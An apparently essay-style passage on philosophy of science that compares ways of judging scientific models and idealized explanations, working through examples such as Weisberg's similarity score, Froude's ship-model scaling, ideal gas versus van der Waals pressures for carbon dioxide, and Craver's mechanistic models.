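### Scoring shared features

Michael Weisberg turned similarity into a score. One lists the attributes and mechanisms of the model and of the target, and sorts them into those that both have, those that only the model has and those that only the target has. Each feature can also carry a weight. With a single weight for each group, the score is

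score = aS / (aS + bM + cT)

where S is the number of shared features, M the number found only in the model, T the number found only in the target, and a, b and c are the weights. Suppose that a model shares 6 features with its target, has 2 that the target lacks, and lacks 4 that the target has.

| Weighting | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| all features count equally | 6 / (6 + 2 + 4) | 0.50 |
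| no penalty for omissions | 6 / (6 + 2) | 0.75 |
| no penalty for additions | 6 / (6 + 4) | 0.60 |
| one shared feature counts five times | 10 / (10 + 2 + 4) | 0.63 |
| one feature found only in the model counts five times | 6 / (6 + 6 + 4) | 0.38 |

The same model can score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.75, depending on the weights. On Weisberg's account, users set the weights to show which similarities matter most to them. This is reasonable up to a point. Von Thünen wanted to study the effect of distance alone, so he had no reason to penalize his model for leaving out rivers, but an official who wants to predict next year's crops in a particular valley does. However, users can also choose weights that raise their model's score. It helps if they derive the weights from a stated purpose before they calculate the score, and then report how much it changes under a critic's weights.

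The score depends on the list of features as much as on the weights. If someone splits one shared feature into two, the equal-weight score rises from 6/12 to 7/13, although the model has not changed. Measures of truthlikeness have the same problem of depending on language.

In 2015 the philosopher Wendy Parker raised another problem, which is that a strict count of features treats a near match as a mismatch. The US Army Corps of Engineers built a scale model of San Francisco Bay to study how its water moves. Such a model should have about the same Froude number as the real bay, which is the speed of the flow divided by √(gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is a typical length. The two numbers were close but not identical, so a strict count treats them as different features, one found only in the model and the other only in the bay. Adding them to the example would lower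 the score from 0.50 to 6/14, or 0.43.

Parker's remedy, which Weisberg accepted, is to replace the exact value with an interval, such as "within 0.02 of the bay's Froude number". Both the model and the bay then have the feature, and the score rises to 7/13, or 0.54. Nguyen and Frigg point out that this works only for numerical features. It is hard to see what interval we could use to judge whether real shoppers are close enough to the perfectly rational shoppers of an economic model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donal Khosrowi concludes that "sharing a feature" has no single meaning. Sometimes it requires exactly the same feature, sometimes a close enough number, and sometimes a feature that is similar enough in another way.

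These repairs save the method, but someone still has to decide how close is close enough for each item on the list, so the score is less objective than it looks. I would use it mainly to make people write down their list.

### Counting correct conclusions

Contessa judges a model by the conclusions that its interpretation allows users to draw. The model is completely faithful if all of them are correct, and partially faithful if some are. His example is a 1930s map of the London Underground. Someone who used it today would wrongly conclude that Liverpool Street is still the last station on the Central line, but many other conclusions would be correct.

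Almost every scientific model is partially faithful by this standard, and so is a map with a single station in the right place. Calculating the percentage of correct conclusions doesn't solve the problem, because anyone can produce as many false conclusions as they like by using "and" to join false ones to the true ones. The same problem defeated Popper's definition of truthlikeness. A judge therefore has to count only the conclusions that users need.

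Critics have mostly attacked the rules of interpretation. In Contessa's standard case, each relevant object in the model stands for exactly one object in the target, and each property for one property. Elay Shech objected that this rules out some kinds of misrepresentation. Suppose green on a map means forest, and loggers have since cut down every tree in the area. On Contessa's account, green cannot stand for a property the area doesn't have, so the map would not represent the area at all, but in fact it represents the area wrongly. José Díez's solution is to match the model with the target as the user conceives of it, which may include forests that aren't there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the objection depends on a very strict reading of Contessa.

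The Ising model is a harder case. Physicists use it to study sudden changes of state, such as a metal becoming magnetic. The model has infinitely many sites, while a metal bar has a finite number of atoms, so nobody can pair sites with atoms one to one. Physicists still draw correct conclusions from the model. Nguyen and Frigg think Díez's version fails here too. Contessa can reply that he never claimed all interpretations have to work by pairing. His definition of faithfulness still holds, since it depends only on whether the conclusions are correct, but he needs a more flexible account of how people reach them.

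### Translating with a key

Nguyen and Frigg offer such an account. They call it DEKI, after its four parts:

- Denotation: the model stands for the target.
- Exemplification: the model has certain features and draws attention to them, as a paint sample does with its colour but not its weight.
- Keying up: a key translates these features into others, which may be very different.
- Imputation: the user ascribes at least one of the translated features to the target.

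The model is accurate if the target really has the features that the user ascribes to it.

Their main example is the ship model in a towing tank, whose drag an engineer cannot simply multiply by the scale. The key comes from William Froude, a British engineer of the nineteenth century. Suppose that a ship 200 m long has to sail at 10 metres per second, and that the model is 2 m long. The two should make the same pattern of waves, and for this they have to move at different speeds:

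model speed = ship speed × √(model length / ship length) = 10 × √(1/100) = 1 metre per second

Suppose the engineer tows the model at this speed and measures a resistance of 1.5 newtons. Froude realized that this has two main parts, which grow at different rates. One is friction, which he calculated with a formula based on experiments in which he dragged planks through water:

friction = f × S × V^1.825

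Here S is the wet surface area, V is the speed, and f depends on the hull's length and roughness. Suppose the formula gives 1.2 newtons for the model and 480,000 for the ship. The model's other 0.3 newtons come from making waves. This wave resistance grows in proportion to the amount of water the hull displaces, which is 100³, or a million, times greater for the ship. The ship's wave resistance is therefore 300,000 newtons, and its total resistance is 780,000.

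Someone who multiplied the measured 1.5 newtons by 100 would get 150 newtons, which would not move a ship, and someone who multiplied it by a million would get 1.5 million newtons, almost twice the right answer. All three people use the same piece of wood and measurement but different keys.

Nguyen and Frigg see this as a problem for Giere, because the model works only if its speed differs from the ship's. A defender of similarity can reply that the speeds differ so that the waves will be similar. Nguyen and Frigg accept this but answer that it doesn't tell the engineer how to get from 1.5 newtons to 780,000. Both sides seem right. The similarity of the waves helps explain why the key works, but the engineer still needs the key. Some keys rest only on convention, such as the use of red for the Central line on the Underground map.

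A key can also handle idealizations. Nguyen and Frigg describe a film stunt in which a car jumps across a half-open drawbridge. Their model replaces the car with a sphere that moves without air resistance. If the bridge has length l and its two halves stand at an angle α, the sphere needs a speed of at least

v = √( g l (1 − cos α) / sin 2α )

For a 60 m bridge at 45 degrees, this is 13.1 metres per second, or 47 km/h. Under Nguyen and Frigg's "limit key", we can conclude that the car's path comes closer to the sphere's as air resistance decreases, and that for any error the planner will accept, some level of air resistance is low enough to keep the error within that limit. We should not conclude that the car needs exactly 47 km/h. For an ordinary car, a rough calculation suggests that air resistance shortens this 17.6 m jump by only about 10 cm.

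The limit key requires that the results approach those of the idealized system smoothly, and in some cases, such as Norton's infinite colony of bacteria, they don't. Each idealization also needs its own argument, and the shape of the car probably matters more here than the air. Nguyen and Frigg admit that scientists can't work through every idealization in this way and have to rely partly on their general knowledge. A key also doesn't correct a bad measurement. If the halves stand at 60 degrees and someone has measured 30, the formula gives 34 km/h when the car needs at least 66.

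Jared Millson and Mark Risjord object that DEKI cannot distinguish justified conclusions from unjustified ones. The person who multiplies by 100 also has a key. Nguyen and Frigg leave scientists to specify the key for each model, and they hold that the reasons for believing a conclusion must come from elsewhere. Zamora Bonilla similarly writes in *Models, representation, and idealization* that people learn whether a model works from observing the world, not from the model. This is a fair defence of DEKI as a theory of what representation is, but anyone judging a model also has to ask what evidence supports its key, such as the experiments that supported Froude's.

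### Adequacy for a purpose

In 2020 Parker argued that we should judge models by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. Accuracy is then only one of several things to consider. A weather model that takes two days to compute tomorrow's weather is inadequate for forecasting, however accurate it is.

The same model can be adequate for one purpose and not for another. Navigators and surveyors can still use Ptolemy's model of the heavens, in which everything circles the Earth, because it gives the positions of the stars and planets well enough. But it doesn't correctly explain why the planets appear where they do. A more faithful model isn't always more useful. Contessa notes that a model of a toboggan run would be more faithful overall if it included the gravitational pull of the sun, but it would be no better at predicting whether the toboggan will go too fast.

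One may object that this turns accuracy into usefulness. A company might attract investors with a model that exaggerates its future profits, and the model would be adequate for that purpose. Mäki argues more generally that being true can't be the same as being useful, because people can successfully use a false model to impress an audience or achieve some other aim.

One reply is that the purpose determines only the question and the acceptable error. If a parent asks whether a toboggan will go faster than 25 km/h, the answer depends on the hill and the snow, not on what the parent would like to hear. Zamora Bonilla gives another reply in defence of truth as a goal of science. A research team may buy a cheap calculator that makes more mistakes than an expensive one. The purchase shows only that the team also cares about money, not that it is indifferent to correct results.

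These replies work when the purpose is to learn about the target. They don't help with the company's model, which is adequate for attracting investors but inaccurate about profits. Anyone judging a model should therefore assess its adequacy for its purpose and its accuracy separately.

### Setting the tolerance

How much error is acceptable in a model depends on its purpose. An error in a pendulum's period that doesn't matter for a child's swing can ruin a clock. The acceptable error also depends on what happens if the model is wrong, and an error in one direction may be much worse than an equal error in the other.

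Contessa wants to know whether his two small daughters can safely go down a hill on a toboggan by themselves. He uses the textbook model of a box sliding down a frictionless slope, in which the box reaches a speed of √(2gh) from a height h. Suppose he considers anything up to 25 km/h safe. For a hill 2 m high, the model gives 22.6 km/h. Friction will make the real toboggan slower, perhaps much slower, but this error is harmless because a slower ride is safer.

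For a hill 3 m high the model gives 27.6 km/h, and the children would have to stay at home. This may deprive them of a safe ride, so a better model is now worth the trouble. With friction between the toboggan and the snow, the speed becomes

v = √( 2gh (1 − μ / tan θ) )

where θ is the angle of the slope and μ measures the friction. For a slope of 15 degrees and μ = 0.1, this gives 21.9 km/h. But the snow may be icier than he thinks, so the new estimate can be too low as well as too high.

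He can work out how much error to accept by comparing the costs. If p is the probability that the toboggan will go faster than 25 km/h, he should let the children go when

p × (cost of an unsafe ride) < (1 − p) × (cost of missing a safe one)

If he considers an unsafe ride 99 times as bad as missing a safe one, p has to be below 1%. If the model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the estimate then has to be at least 2.33 standard deviations below the limit. It is 3.1 km/h below, so the standard deviation can be at most about 1.3 km/h.

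| How bad an unsafe ride is, compared with missing a safe one | Highest acceptable probability of an unsafe ride | Largest acceptable standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| equally bad | 50% | no limit |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 2.4 km/h |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 1.3 km/h |
| 999 times as bad | 0.1% | 1.0 km/h |

The tolerance also depends on how close the estimate is to the limit. On a gentler hill with an estimate of 15 km/h, a standard deviation of 4.3 km/h would be good enough for a parent who wants to keep the risk below 1%. The last row of the table is the least reliable, because a bell curve often underestimates rare large errors, such as those caused by a sheet of ice under the snow.

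Two parents can agree about a model and its errors but disagree about whether it is accurate enough, because one worries more about accidents. If whoever evaluates the model reports the size of the error separately from the verdict, each parent can decide how much error to accept.

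## Deciding whether an explanation may contain false assumptions

Most debates about false assumptions in explanations start from two conditions that the philosopher Carl Hempel set in the mid-twentieth century. The fact being explained must follow logically from the laws and circumstances that the explanation cites, and those laws and circumstances must be true. Niiniluoto (2018) reports in *Explanation by Idealized Theories* that Hempel required truth, and not just good evidence, because otherwise an argument could stop being an explanation whenever new evidence turned up against it.

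The truth condition suits everyday explanations. It makes no sense to say that a house burned down because of faulty wiring and that the wiring was fine, to adapt an example from *Non-Factive Understanding* by Doyle, Egan and colleagues. But physicists explain how gases behave by assuming that gas particles have no size and do not affect each other, which they know is false.

Factivism, also called veritism about explanation, is the view that only true content can explain or give understanding. Most people in this debate treat explanation and understanding together, since a good explanation should help someone understand.

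### The same assumption at two volumes

For one mole of gas (44 grams in the case of carbon dioxide), the ideal gas law is

PV = RT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the absolute temperature and R a constant. Van der Waals' equation adds two corrections:

P = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

Here a measures how strongly the molecules attract each other, and b measures how much room they take up. For carbon dioxide, a is 3.640 L²·bar/mol² and b is 0.04267 L/mol. With these values, the temperature above which no pressure can liquefy the gas is 8a/(27Rb) = 304 K, which agrees with measurements. At 300 K, RT is 0.083145 × 300 = 24.943 litre-bars.

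| | 22.4 litres | 1 litre |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law, RT/V | 24.943 / 22.4 = 1.1135 bar | 24.943 / 1 = 24.943 bar |
| RT/(V − b) | 24.943 / 22.357 = 1.1157 bar | 24.943 / 0.95733 = 26.055 bar |
| a/V² | 3.640 / 501.76 = 0.0073 bar | 3.640 / 1 = 3.640 bar |
| Van der Waals' equation | 1.1084 bar | 22.415 bar |
| Ideal gas law too high by | 0.46% | 11.3% |

Van der Waals' equation is also inexact, but it is close enough to serve as the standard here. The molecules are the same at both volumes, so the assumption that they are points that don't interact is equally false in both cases, though it matters far more when they are crowded together.

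Doyle and colleagues point out that philosophers often confuse the gas law with this assumption. The law doesn't mention particles at all. It relates pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas, and at 22.4 litres it is nearly right. The assumption is a premise from which physicists derive the law. They add up the states that the gas can be in, weighted by how probable each one is. If a particle ignores all the others, the number of states open to it is proportional to the volume, so for N particles the sum is

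Z = Vᴺ × (a factor that does not depend on V)

The pressure follows from how this sum changes with the volume:

P = kT × d(ln Z)/dV = NkT/V

where k is Boltzmann's constant. For one mole, Nk equals R, and this is the ideal gas law. Without the assumption, the states open to each particle depend on where all the others are, and the derivation stalls at its first step. The assumption doesn't even fit the rest of the theory, because particles that never interacted would never settle down to a common temperature.

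Someone judging an explanation may therefore have to decide whether a slightly inaccurate law can explain a pressure, and whether a plainly false premise can explain that law.

### Approximate explanation

Hempel himself relaxed his first condition. According to Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's year divided by the cube of its average distance from the sun is the same for every planet. Newton's theory implies that this ratio is 4π²/(G(M + m)), where G is the gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass and m is the planet's. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so its ratio is about 0.1% lower than that of a very light planet. Newton's theory therefore implies only something very close to Kepler's law, and Hempel accepted this as an approximate explanation.

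Niiniluoto also relaxes the second condition, requiring the explaining theory to be truthlike rather than true. In one respect this is stricter than Hempel's condition, because a true but uninformative theory would not meet it. He measures the truthlikeness of the theory as a whole, so it may include an assumption that is far from true, such as that there are infinitely many particles.

Niiniluoto's treatment of the gas builds on the Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak, who wrote the hidden assumptions into the law: "if a = 0 and b = 0, then PV = RT". Nowak read the "if" as in elementary logic, which makes the sentence true merely because a and b are not zero. That reading also makes "if a = 0 and b = 0, then PV = 7RT" true. Niiniluoto reads the first sentence as a claim about how a gas would behave if a and b were zero, that is, if its molecules did not attract each other and had no size. On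 his reading, van der Waals' equation implies it and rules out the second.

On this account, the ideal gas law explains the pressure at 22.4 litres for anyone who can accept an error of half a percent. At 1 litre, someone who needs the pressure to within 1% has to include the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, which the law leaves out.

An inaccurate law can also serve as a baseline. Frank Hindriks, whom Niiniluoto discusses, is interested in questions such as why the pressure in the 1-litre container is 22.4 bar rather than the 24.9 that the ideal gas law predicts. Attraction between the molecules lowers the pressure by 3.6 bar, while their size raises it by only 1.1. Hindriks does not require either theory to be close to the truth. I agree about the ideal gas law for this question, but the corrections do have to be close to the truth, or the answer would be wrong.

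### Counting only the truths

Strict factivists keep Hempel's truth condition and deny that idealizations violate it. According to Insa Lawler, falsehoods enable people to understand, but only the truths people extract from them are part of what they understand. Christopher Pincock similarly holds that a genuine explanation consists entirely of true statements, and that idealizations help in some other way. Ross (2021) adds in *The Truth About Better Understanding?* that people can extract truths from a source without realizing that it is false.

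Ross discusses Elgin's example of a child who learns that humans descended from apes. Elgin considers this strictly false, on the grounds that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. The child still understands more than before. Ross attributes this to other beliefs the child acquires, such as that humans have non-human ancestors and that they changed gradually. A child who thinks that apes turned into humans overnight understands less, although both children believe the same falsehood. If two children already hold all the same true beliefs, and only one is told that humans descended from apes, Ross sees no gain in understanding if that child draws no further true conclusions.

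The same goes for a model of crows in British Columbia that open whelks by dropping them onto rocks from about 5 metres. The model treats all flight as horizontal and gives every crow the same metabolism. A reader who misses these simplifications can still learn that large whelks break more easily than small ones, and that 5 metres is a good balance between the effort of flying and the chance of breaking the shell.

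This suggests judging an explanation by writing down what users conclude from it and checking each conclusion. For example, users of the ideal gas law may conclude that halving the volume roughly doubles the pressure. This is right for the gas at 22.4 litres, where van der Waals' equation gives a factor of 1.99. At 1 litre the factor is only 1.78, so the conclusion is false.

Without the word "about", the claim that halving the volume doubles the pressure is false at 22.4 litres too, and Ross says that some of his extracted truths hold only as generalizations or approximations. Strict factivists therefore need to set a tolerance, just as Niiniluoto does. They also need to explain what truth, if any, underlies the false premise in the derivation.

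### Reading an idealization as a claim about what matters

Michael Strevens holds that a good explanation identifies the factors that make a difference to what it explains. A stray baseball and the players' shouts both make a window's molecules vibrate, but only the ball makes a difference to whether the window breaks. When physicists set the forces between gas molecules to zero, they are, on his view, saying that these forces make no difference to whether the gas law approximately holds. The premise looks false but is true when read this way.

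This gives the right answers for carbon dioxide. The size of the molecules and the forces between them hardly matter at 22.4 litres, but they do at 1 litre. Anyone judging an explanation can check whether a factor matters by putting it back and seeing how much the result changes.

The factors should be put back one at a time, because their effects can cancel. At 1 litre and 1,000 K, the ideal gas law gives 83.14 bar and van der Waals' equation gives 83.21, a difference of less than 0.1%. But the size of the molecules adds 3.7 bar and their attraction subtracts 3.6, so it would be wrong to infer from the close fit that either factor is negligible.

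Strevens also thinks that an idealized explanation is better than the accurate version, because it shows what is irrelevant. This advantage seems small, because one can add to the accurate version that the forces between the molecules hardly matter here.

Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, goes further and allows researchers to idealize factors that do make a difference, if those factors are unimportant to what they want to know. Suppose a physicist heats the litre of carbon dioxide from 300 K to 330 K and asks why the pressure rises. Van der Waals' equation gives a rise of 2.61 bar, and the ideal gas law gives 2.49. The attraction between the molecules has no effect on the rise, because its term in van der Waals' equation, a/V², does not contain the temperature. The physicist can ignore the attraction even though it lowers the pressure itself by 3.6 bar. Strevens could agree, since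 the attraction makes no difference to the rise. The two views differ only when a researcher ignores something that does affect the fact being explained.

Strevens is hard to classify. Ross lists him among the philosophers sympathetic to strict factivism, Taylor (2023) uses him to illustrate quasi-factivism in *Afactivism about understanding cognition*, and Doyle and colleagues count him as a non-factivist. A judge can use his test without deciding which classification is right.

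### Asking for approximate truth

Quasi-factivists require only that an explanation be approximately true, or true in its central claims. Kareem Khalifa defended such a view in a 2017 book, treating idealizations as aids for reaching an approximately true explanation. Moti Mizrahi applies the idea to the ideal gas law, which he regards as approximately true at low pressures and high temperatures. Van der Waals' equation improves on the law because it covers more conditions and explains why real gases deviate from the law.

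This works well for the law but not for the premise. Doyle and colleagues (including Khalifa, who argues against quasi-factivism here) compare the premise with saying at 3:01 that it is three o'clock, which is off by a minute. "The particles do not interact" is not slightly off in the same way, because more than a few of them interact. A quasi-factivist could call the premise peripheral, but the derivation depends on it. Doyle and colleagues suspect that "central" may come to mean whatever has to be true for quasi-factivism to hold.

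A better reply is to replace the premise. Physicists can also derive an equation that includes the interactions, known as the virial expansion:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

The B term accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, the C term for those between groups of three, and so on. Van der Waals' equation implies that B is b − a/RT, or −0.103 litres for carbon dioxide at 300 K. B/V is therefore −0.0046 at 22.4 litres, which is small enough for the ideal gas law to work, and −0.103 at 1 litre, which is large enough to make it fail.

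Doyle and colleagues reply that this derivation also needs an idealization, because the volume and the number of particles have to approach infinity. They acknowledge that Norton's work may offer a way to avoid this idealization. In his terms, one can discard the infinite gas and keep an inexact description of the real one. That should satisfy anyone who only wants to know why the law holds to within half a percent, so quasi-factivists seem able to do without the false premise here. It is less clear that doing without it helps people understand the law better.

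### Falsehoods that are true enough

Non-factivists hold that false content can be essential to understanding. Elgin calls such content a "felicitous falsehood" if it does its job despite being inaccurate. It has to be true enough for the purpose but need not be approximately true. She argues that scientists should neglect some features of the world, because too much information hides the patterns they are looking for. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she writes that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealized models to understand the regularities of fluid dynamics.

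An explanation can leave out details without saying anything false. A complete and true record of the collisions in a container of carbon dioxide would make it very hard to see that the same amount of helium, at the same volume and temperature, has almost the same pressure. This is a reason to omit the collisions, but not a reason to say anything false, since "At 22.4 litres both gases are within 1% of the ideal pressure" is true and doesn't mention them. Anyone defending false assumptions therefore has to show that they achieve something truths cannot, or at least that truths do no better.

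Doyle and colleagues accept this burden, and they only try to show a tie. On their definition, non-factivism is correct if some false statement provides understanding, and if neither dropping it nor replacing it with something more accurate would provide better understanding. They compare the two derivations of the gas law by what each is good for:

- The idealized derivation is easier to calculate, and makes it more vivid that the interactions don't matter.
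- The virial derivation does better at showing why they don't.
- Both explain the law, and both help physicists build new models, although physicists have usually built the idealized version first.

The result of this comparison depends on the question. Explaining why carbon dioxide deviates from the ideal pressure more than helium does requires including the interactions between molecules. A student who asks why all dilute gases behave alike may learn more from the simple derivation that ignores them.

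Their most striking example is liquid helium. Physicists have treated it as a gas of quantum particles that do not interact, which is far from true of any liquid. This model predicts that the helium changes into a new state at 3.3 K. Helium does become a superfluid, which flows without friction, but at 2.17 K. The model is right that a change occurs, but its predicted temperature is about 50% too high. I would count this as a partial explanation of why the change happens, but not of why it happens at 2.17 K. Niiniluoto's account allows a stricter verdict, that the model's success rests on an analogy between the liquid and a gas and explains nothing.

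Non-factivists can accept that truth is the ultimate aim. Doyle and colleagues say that falsehoods may be valuable only because they lead to truths, for example about which factors are irrelevant. Le Bihan reads Elgin similarly in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, and Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, also thinks that veritists can account for the practices Elgin describes. The remaining dispute with Ross is then rather small, because both sides treat the false premise as a means of reaching truths and disagree about whether it is part of the understanding.

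### Giving up the literal reading

Frigg and Nguyen (2019), in *Mirrors without warnings*, describe the whole problem as a conflict between three claims:

1. Only what is true is acceptable.
2. One has to take the claims of science literally.
3. Much of what science produces is acceptable but literally false.

Elgin gives up the first claim. Frigg and Nguyen give up the second, comparing models to a car's wing mirror, which makes the traffic behind look further away than it is. Drivers who know this are not deceived, because they don't take the image literally. Similarly, users of a model can interpret it with what Frigg and Nguyen's DEKI account calls a key, which can turn "no interactions" in the model into "negligible interactions" in the gas. Strevens's reading is one such key, but it covers only factors that the model sets to zero or another extreme value.

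Frigg and Nguyen admit that their arguments are not decisive. One is that giving up truth would force philosophers to rethink much else that they have built on it, including the debate over scientific realism. They also note that scientists rarely write down their keys, the rules for translating a model's features into claims about its target.

Using the key just given, a judge would correctly count the model's claim about the gas as true at 22.4 litres and false at 1 litre. But as with Mäki's commentary, the users have to settle the key beforehand. Otherwise a defender could say that "no interactions" meant "interactions that change the pressure by 11%".

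### Potochnik's case against the truth requirement

In *Abandoning Veritism* (2026), Angela Potochnik asks why anyone should want to keep veritism, rather than trying to prove it impossible, and thinks that the burden of proof lies with its defenders. In her view, the ideal gas law should be approximately true of the gases it explains, but the assumption that their molecules are point particles need not be. The assumption describes a gas as simpler than it is, rather than just leaving details out, and so conveys that the forces between the molecules don't prevent the gas from following the general pattern.

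She argues that a truth requirement leaves three features of scientific practice unexplained:

- **Idealized explanations persist when more realistic ones are available.** Scientists go on using the ideal gas law although they have van der Waals' equation. Similarly, evolutionary ecologists use game theory, which ignores how animals inherit their traits, although they could use more accurate genetic models. Even if veritism permits some departure from the truth, she says, it seems that scientists should keep the departure as small as possible.
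- **Scientists often have several explanations of the same thing.** One biologist explains cooperation between two species by how it benefits both, and another by the genetic changes that produced it. If truth were the aim, they should work towards a single, realistic account. Instead they keep separate, simpler ones, each of which applies to many other cases.
- **Explanations reflect the interests of the people who develop them.** In North America, mountain bluebirds settle in areas after a wildfire, and the more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. Researchers may want to know why western bluebirds are so aggressive, why only some of them move into new areas, or whether the two species interbreed. Each question calls for different idealizations.

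Potochnik grants that explanations undoubtedly need to meet some requirement of accuracy. She denies only that everything that contributes to an explanation has to be true or approximately true.

All three features are real, but they are mainly evidence against the view that scientists should always want more truth. Hempel's condition sets only a minimum, which an explanation can meet while leaving out nearly everything. The second and third features don't seem to be a problem for the condition, because two biologists can give true answers to different questions about the same birds. The first is harder to accommodate, because scientists keep a premise they know to be false even though they could replace it.

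Emily Sullivan and Khalifa would say that false assumptions have a merely practical benefit. Potochnik replies in effect that an explanation has to produce understanding in someone, and that too much detail can prevent this. She therefore counts the gain in clarity as part of what makes the explanation succeed. I think she is right that clarity matters, but someone judging an explanation can report its clarity and accuracy separately, without deciding whether the two belong in the same category.

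Another objection is that idealized explanations are true of patterns, even if not of particular things. For example, the ideal gas law is exactly true of ideal gases. Potochnik agrees, but points out that the explanation was supposed to be about real gases, whose molecules are not points.

Potochnik considers her view compatible with scientific realism, because scientists can still gain knowledge of real patterns. Pincock (2022), in *Understanding the success of science*, argues that it is incompatible with at least his own defence of realism. His defence requires scientists to grasp that a phenomenon occurs independently of what they and their community do, and he argues that her account cannot supply this grasp. Collin Rice takes a middle position in *Understanding Realism*. He accepts that the best models distort their targets throughout, and asks realists to defend the accuracy of the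 understanding scientists gain from them.

### When nobody agrees on what is idealized

All these answers assume that people know which parts of an explanation are false. Taylor argues that cognitive scientists often disagree about this. He therefore proposes, for the time being, a view he calls afactivism, on which the truth of an explanation of cognition is irrelevant to whether it provides understanding.

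He illustrates the problem with the gas example. Suppose physicists could not agree whether "the particles do not interact" was an idealization or a fact. Strict factivists could not say which of the extracted beliefs were true, so they could not say what anybody had understood. Quasi-factivists and non-factivists would be no better off, because they have to know which statements are false before they can say whether falsehoods help.

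This shows that we cannot always apply a test of truth, but truth may still matter. Physicists who disagreed about the particles could compress the gas to 1 litre and find the pressure well below the ideal value. Where nobody has thought of a comparable experiment, it seems better to say that the question is still open.

### Disagreements that change the verdict

The sides now agree that idealizations help scientists explain things, that explanations have to be accurate in some way, and that scientists can use a premise in a derivation without believing it. Nearly everyone would accept the idealized derivation as at least a useful part of explaining why carbon dioxide roughly obeys the gas law at 22.4 litres. Only Hempel's original condition, applied literally, rules it out. Nobody should accept the ideal gas law alone as an explanation of why the pressure at 1 litre is 22.4 bar, since the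 law gives the wrong pressure.

Some disagreements do affect whether an explanation is acceptable, such as the one over premises that are not even approximately true. A non-factivist can accept the model of liquid helium as it stands, but a quasi-factivist has to find an approximately true claim behind it or reject it. Some philosophers are stricter still about explanations that claim to describe an actual mechanism, and insist that the parts and activities in the explanation be the real ones.

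One's view of false assumptions can also affect which of two explanations one prefers. If a more accurate derivation is available, it is the better explanation on Mizrahi's view, while Doyle and colleagues may consider the two equally good or prefer the simpler one. Someone choosing between them can often decide by asking whether the question is about the general pattern or the deviations from it.

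Finally, people disagree about users who don't know that an explanation is idealized. Ross reports that John Greco would credit such a person with understanding the model but not the gas. Ross would credit them with understanding the gas to the extent that their conclusions are true. A student who believes that molecules never interact will predict the pressure at 22.4 litres almost perfectly, and Ross's verdict seems fair. But the student will expect carbon dioxide to remain a gas however hard one compresses it, and at 300 K it turns into a liquid at about 67 bar.

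## Testing whether a mechanistic explanation is true

A mechanistic explanation shows how the parts of a system, through their activities and organization, produce a phenomenon. Examples include explanations of how the heart pumps blood and how a nerve cell fires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the "new mechanists" of the late twentieth century hoped to replace the approach of logical empiricists such as Hempel. Most of them insist that an explanation describe the parts and activities that actually produce the phenomenon, even if it could predict well without doing so.

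Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), gives examples of models that predict well without explaining. One is Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

λ = 364.56 × n²/(n² − 4) nanometres

For n = 3 the formula gives 656.2 nanometres, within 0.1 nanometres of the measured wavelength of hydrogen's red line. But it contains no information about what happens inside a hydrogen atom.

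Craver's main reason for wanting more is practical. People who know the mechanism can work out what will happen when somebody changes a part of it, while people who know only the pattern may be unable to predict what happens once conditions change. He cites an experiment by Daniel Povinelli, who gave chimpanzees a stick and a clear tube with a peanut inside, next to a trap in the tube's floor. Only three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end further from the peanut, which kept the peanut out of the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and had no effect, those three still used the far end. Craver concludes that they had learned a rule and not how the trap works. The evidence is rather weak, because the far end also works when the tube is upside down, so they lost nothing by keeping to the rule. The practical argument doesn't depend on this experiment,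 though, since an engineer, for example, needs to know what is inside a pump to repair it.

### Craver's three distinctions

Craver separates three ways in which a model can fall short of a full explanation.

A **phenomenal model** describes what a system does but not how it does it. Snell's law, for example, gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from air into glass, but doesn't explain why the light bends. An explanatory model also describes at least some of the mechanism.

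A **sketch** describes part of a mechanism and leaves gaps. Some gaps are easy to see, such as those marked with a question mark in a diagram. Words like "encode" and "process" can hide others, because they name an activity without specifying what it consists of. The opposite of a sketch is an ideally complete description, which includes everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Craver thinks that few if any models come close, and that a complete one would be too unwieldy to use.

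A **how-possibly model** describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, while a **how-actually model** describes the one that does. For example, two sticks with logarithmic scales can multiply 2 by 3. Sliding one along the other adds the lengths for 2 and 3, 0.301 + 0.477 = 0.778, and the number with that logarithm is 6. This mechanism multiplies correctly, but it isn't how people multiply in their heads.

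A model can do well on one of these distinctions and badly on another. "The heart moves blood by contracting" is very sketchy but describes the actual mechanism. A complete blueprint of the two sticks is still only a how-possibly model of mental arithmetic.

### The mapping rule

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned these ideas into a rule for mathematical models, the model-to-mechanism-mapping rule, or 3M. Under this rule, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts.

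One of their test cases is a model of finger movements, which Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, describes in detail. People move both index fingers from side to side in time with a metronome. They can do this in mirror image, with both fingers pointing inwards and then outwards, or in parallel, with both pointing left and then right. If the metronome speeds up, people who began in parallel involuntarily switch to mirror image at a certain speed. The model, which Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985, uses a single variable φ for how far the fingers are out of step:

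dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The mirror pattern is φ = 0 and the parallel pattern is φ = 180 degrees. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster. A small deviation ε from the parallel pattern changes at the rate (a − 4b)ε, so it dies out only if b/a is greater than 1/4. Near the mirror pattern the rate is −(a + 4b)ε, so the deviation dies out at any speed. The equation therefore allows a switch from parallel to mirror but not the reverse, which is what experimenters observe.

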